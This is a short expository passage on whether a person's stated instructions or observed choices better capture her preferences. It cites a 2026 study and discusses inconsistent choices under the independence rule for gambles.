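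Instructions may also convey less than people think. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two of a person's choices predicted her preferences as well as a prompt she had written, mainly because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. When asked which method would represent them better, people often picked the less accurate one. Choices had the largest advantage among people who tended to break the independence rule for gambles. Their choices count as inconsistent under the standard theory, yet those choices predicted what else they would choose better than their own descriptions did. Even so, a system that correctly predicts both of the student's answers still has to decide which one to act on.
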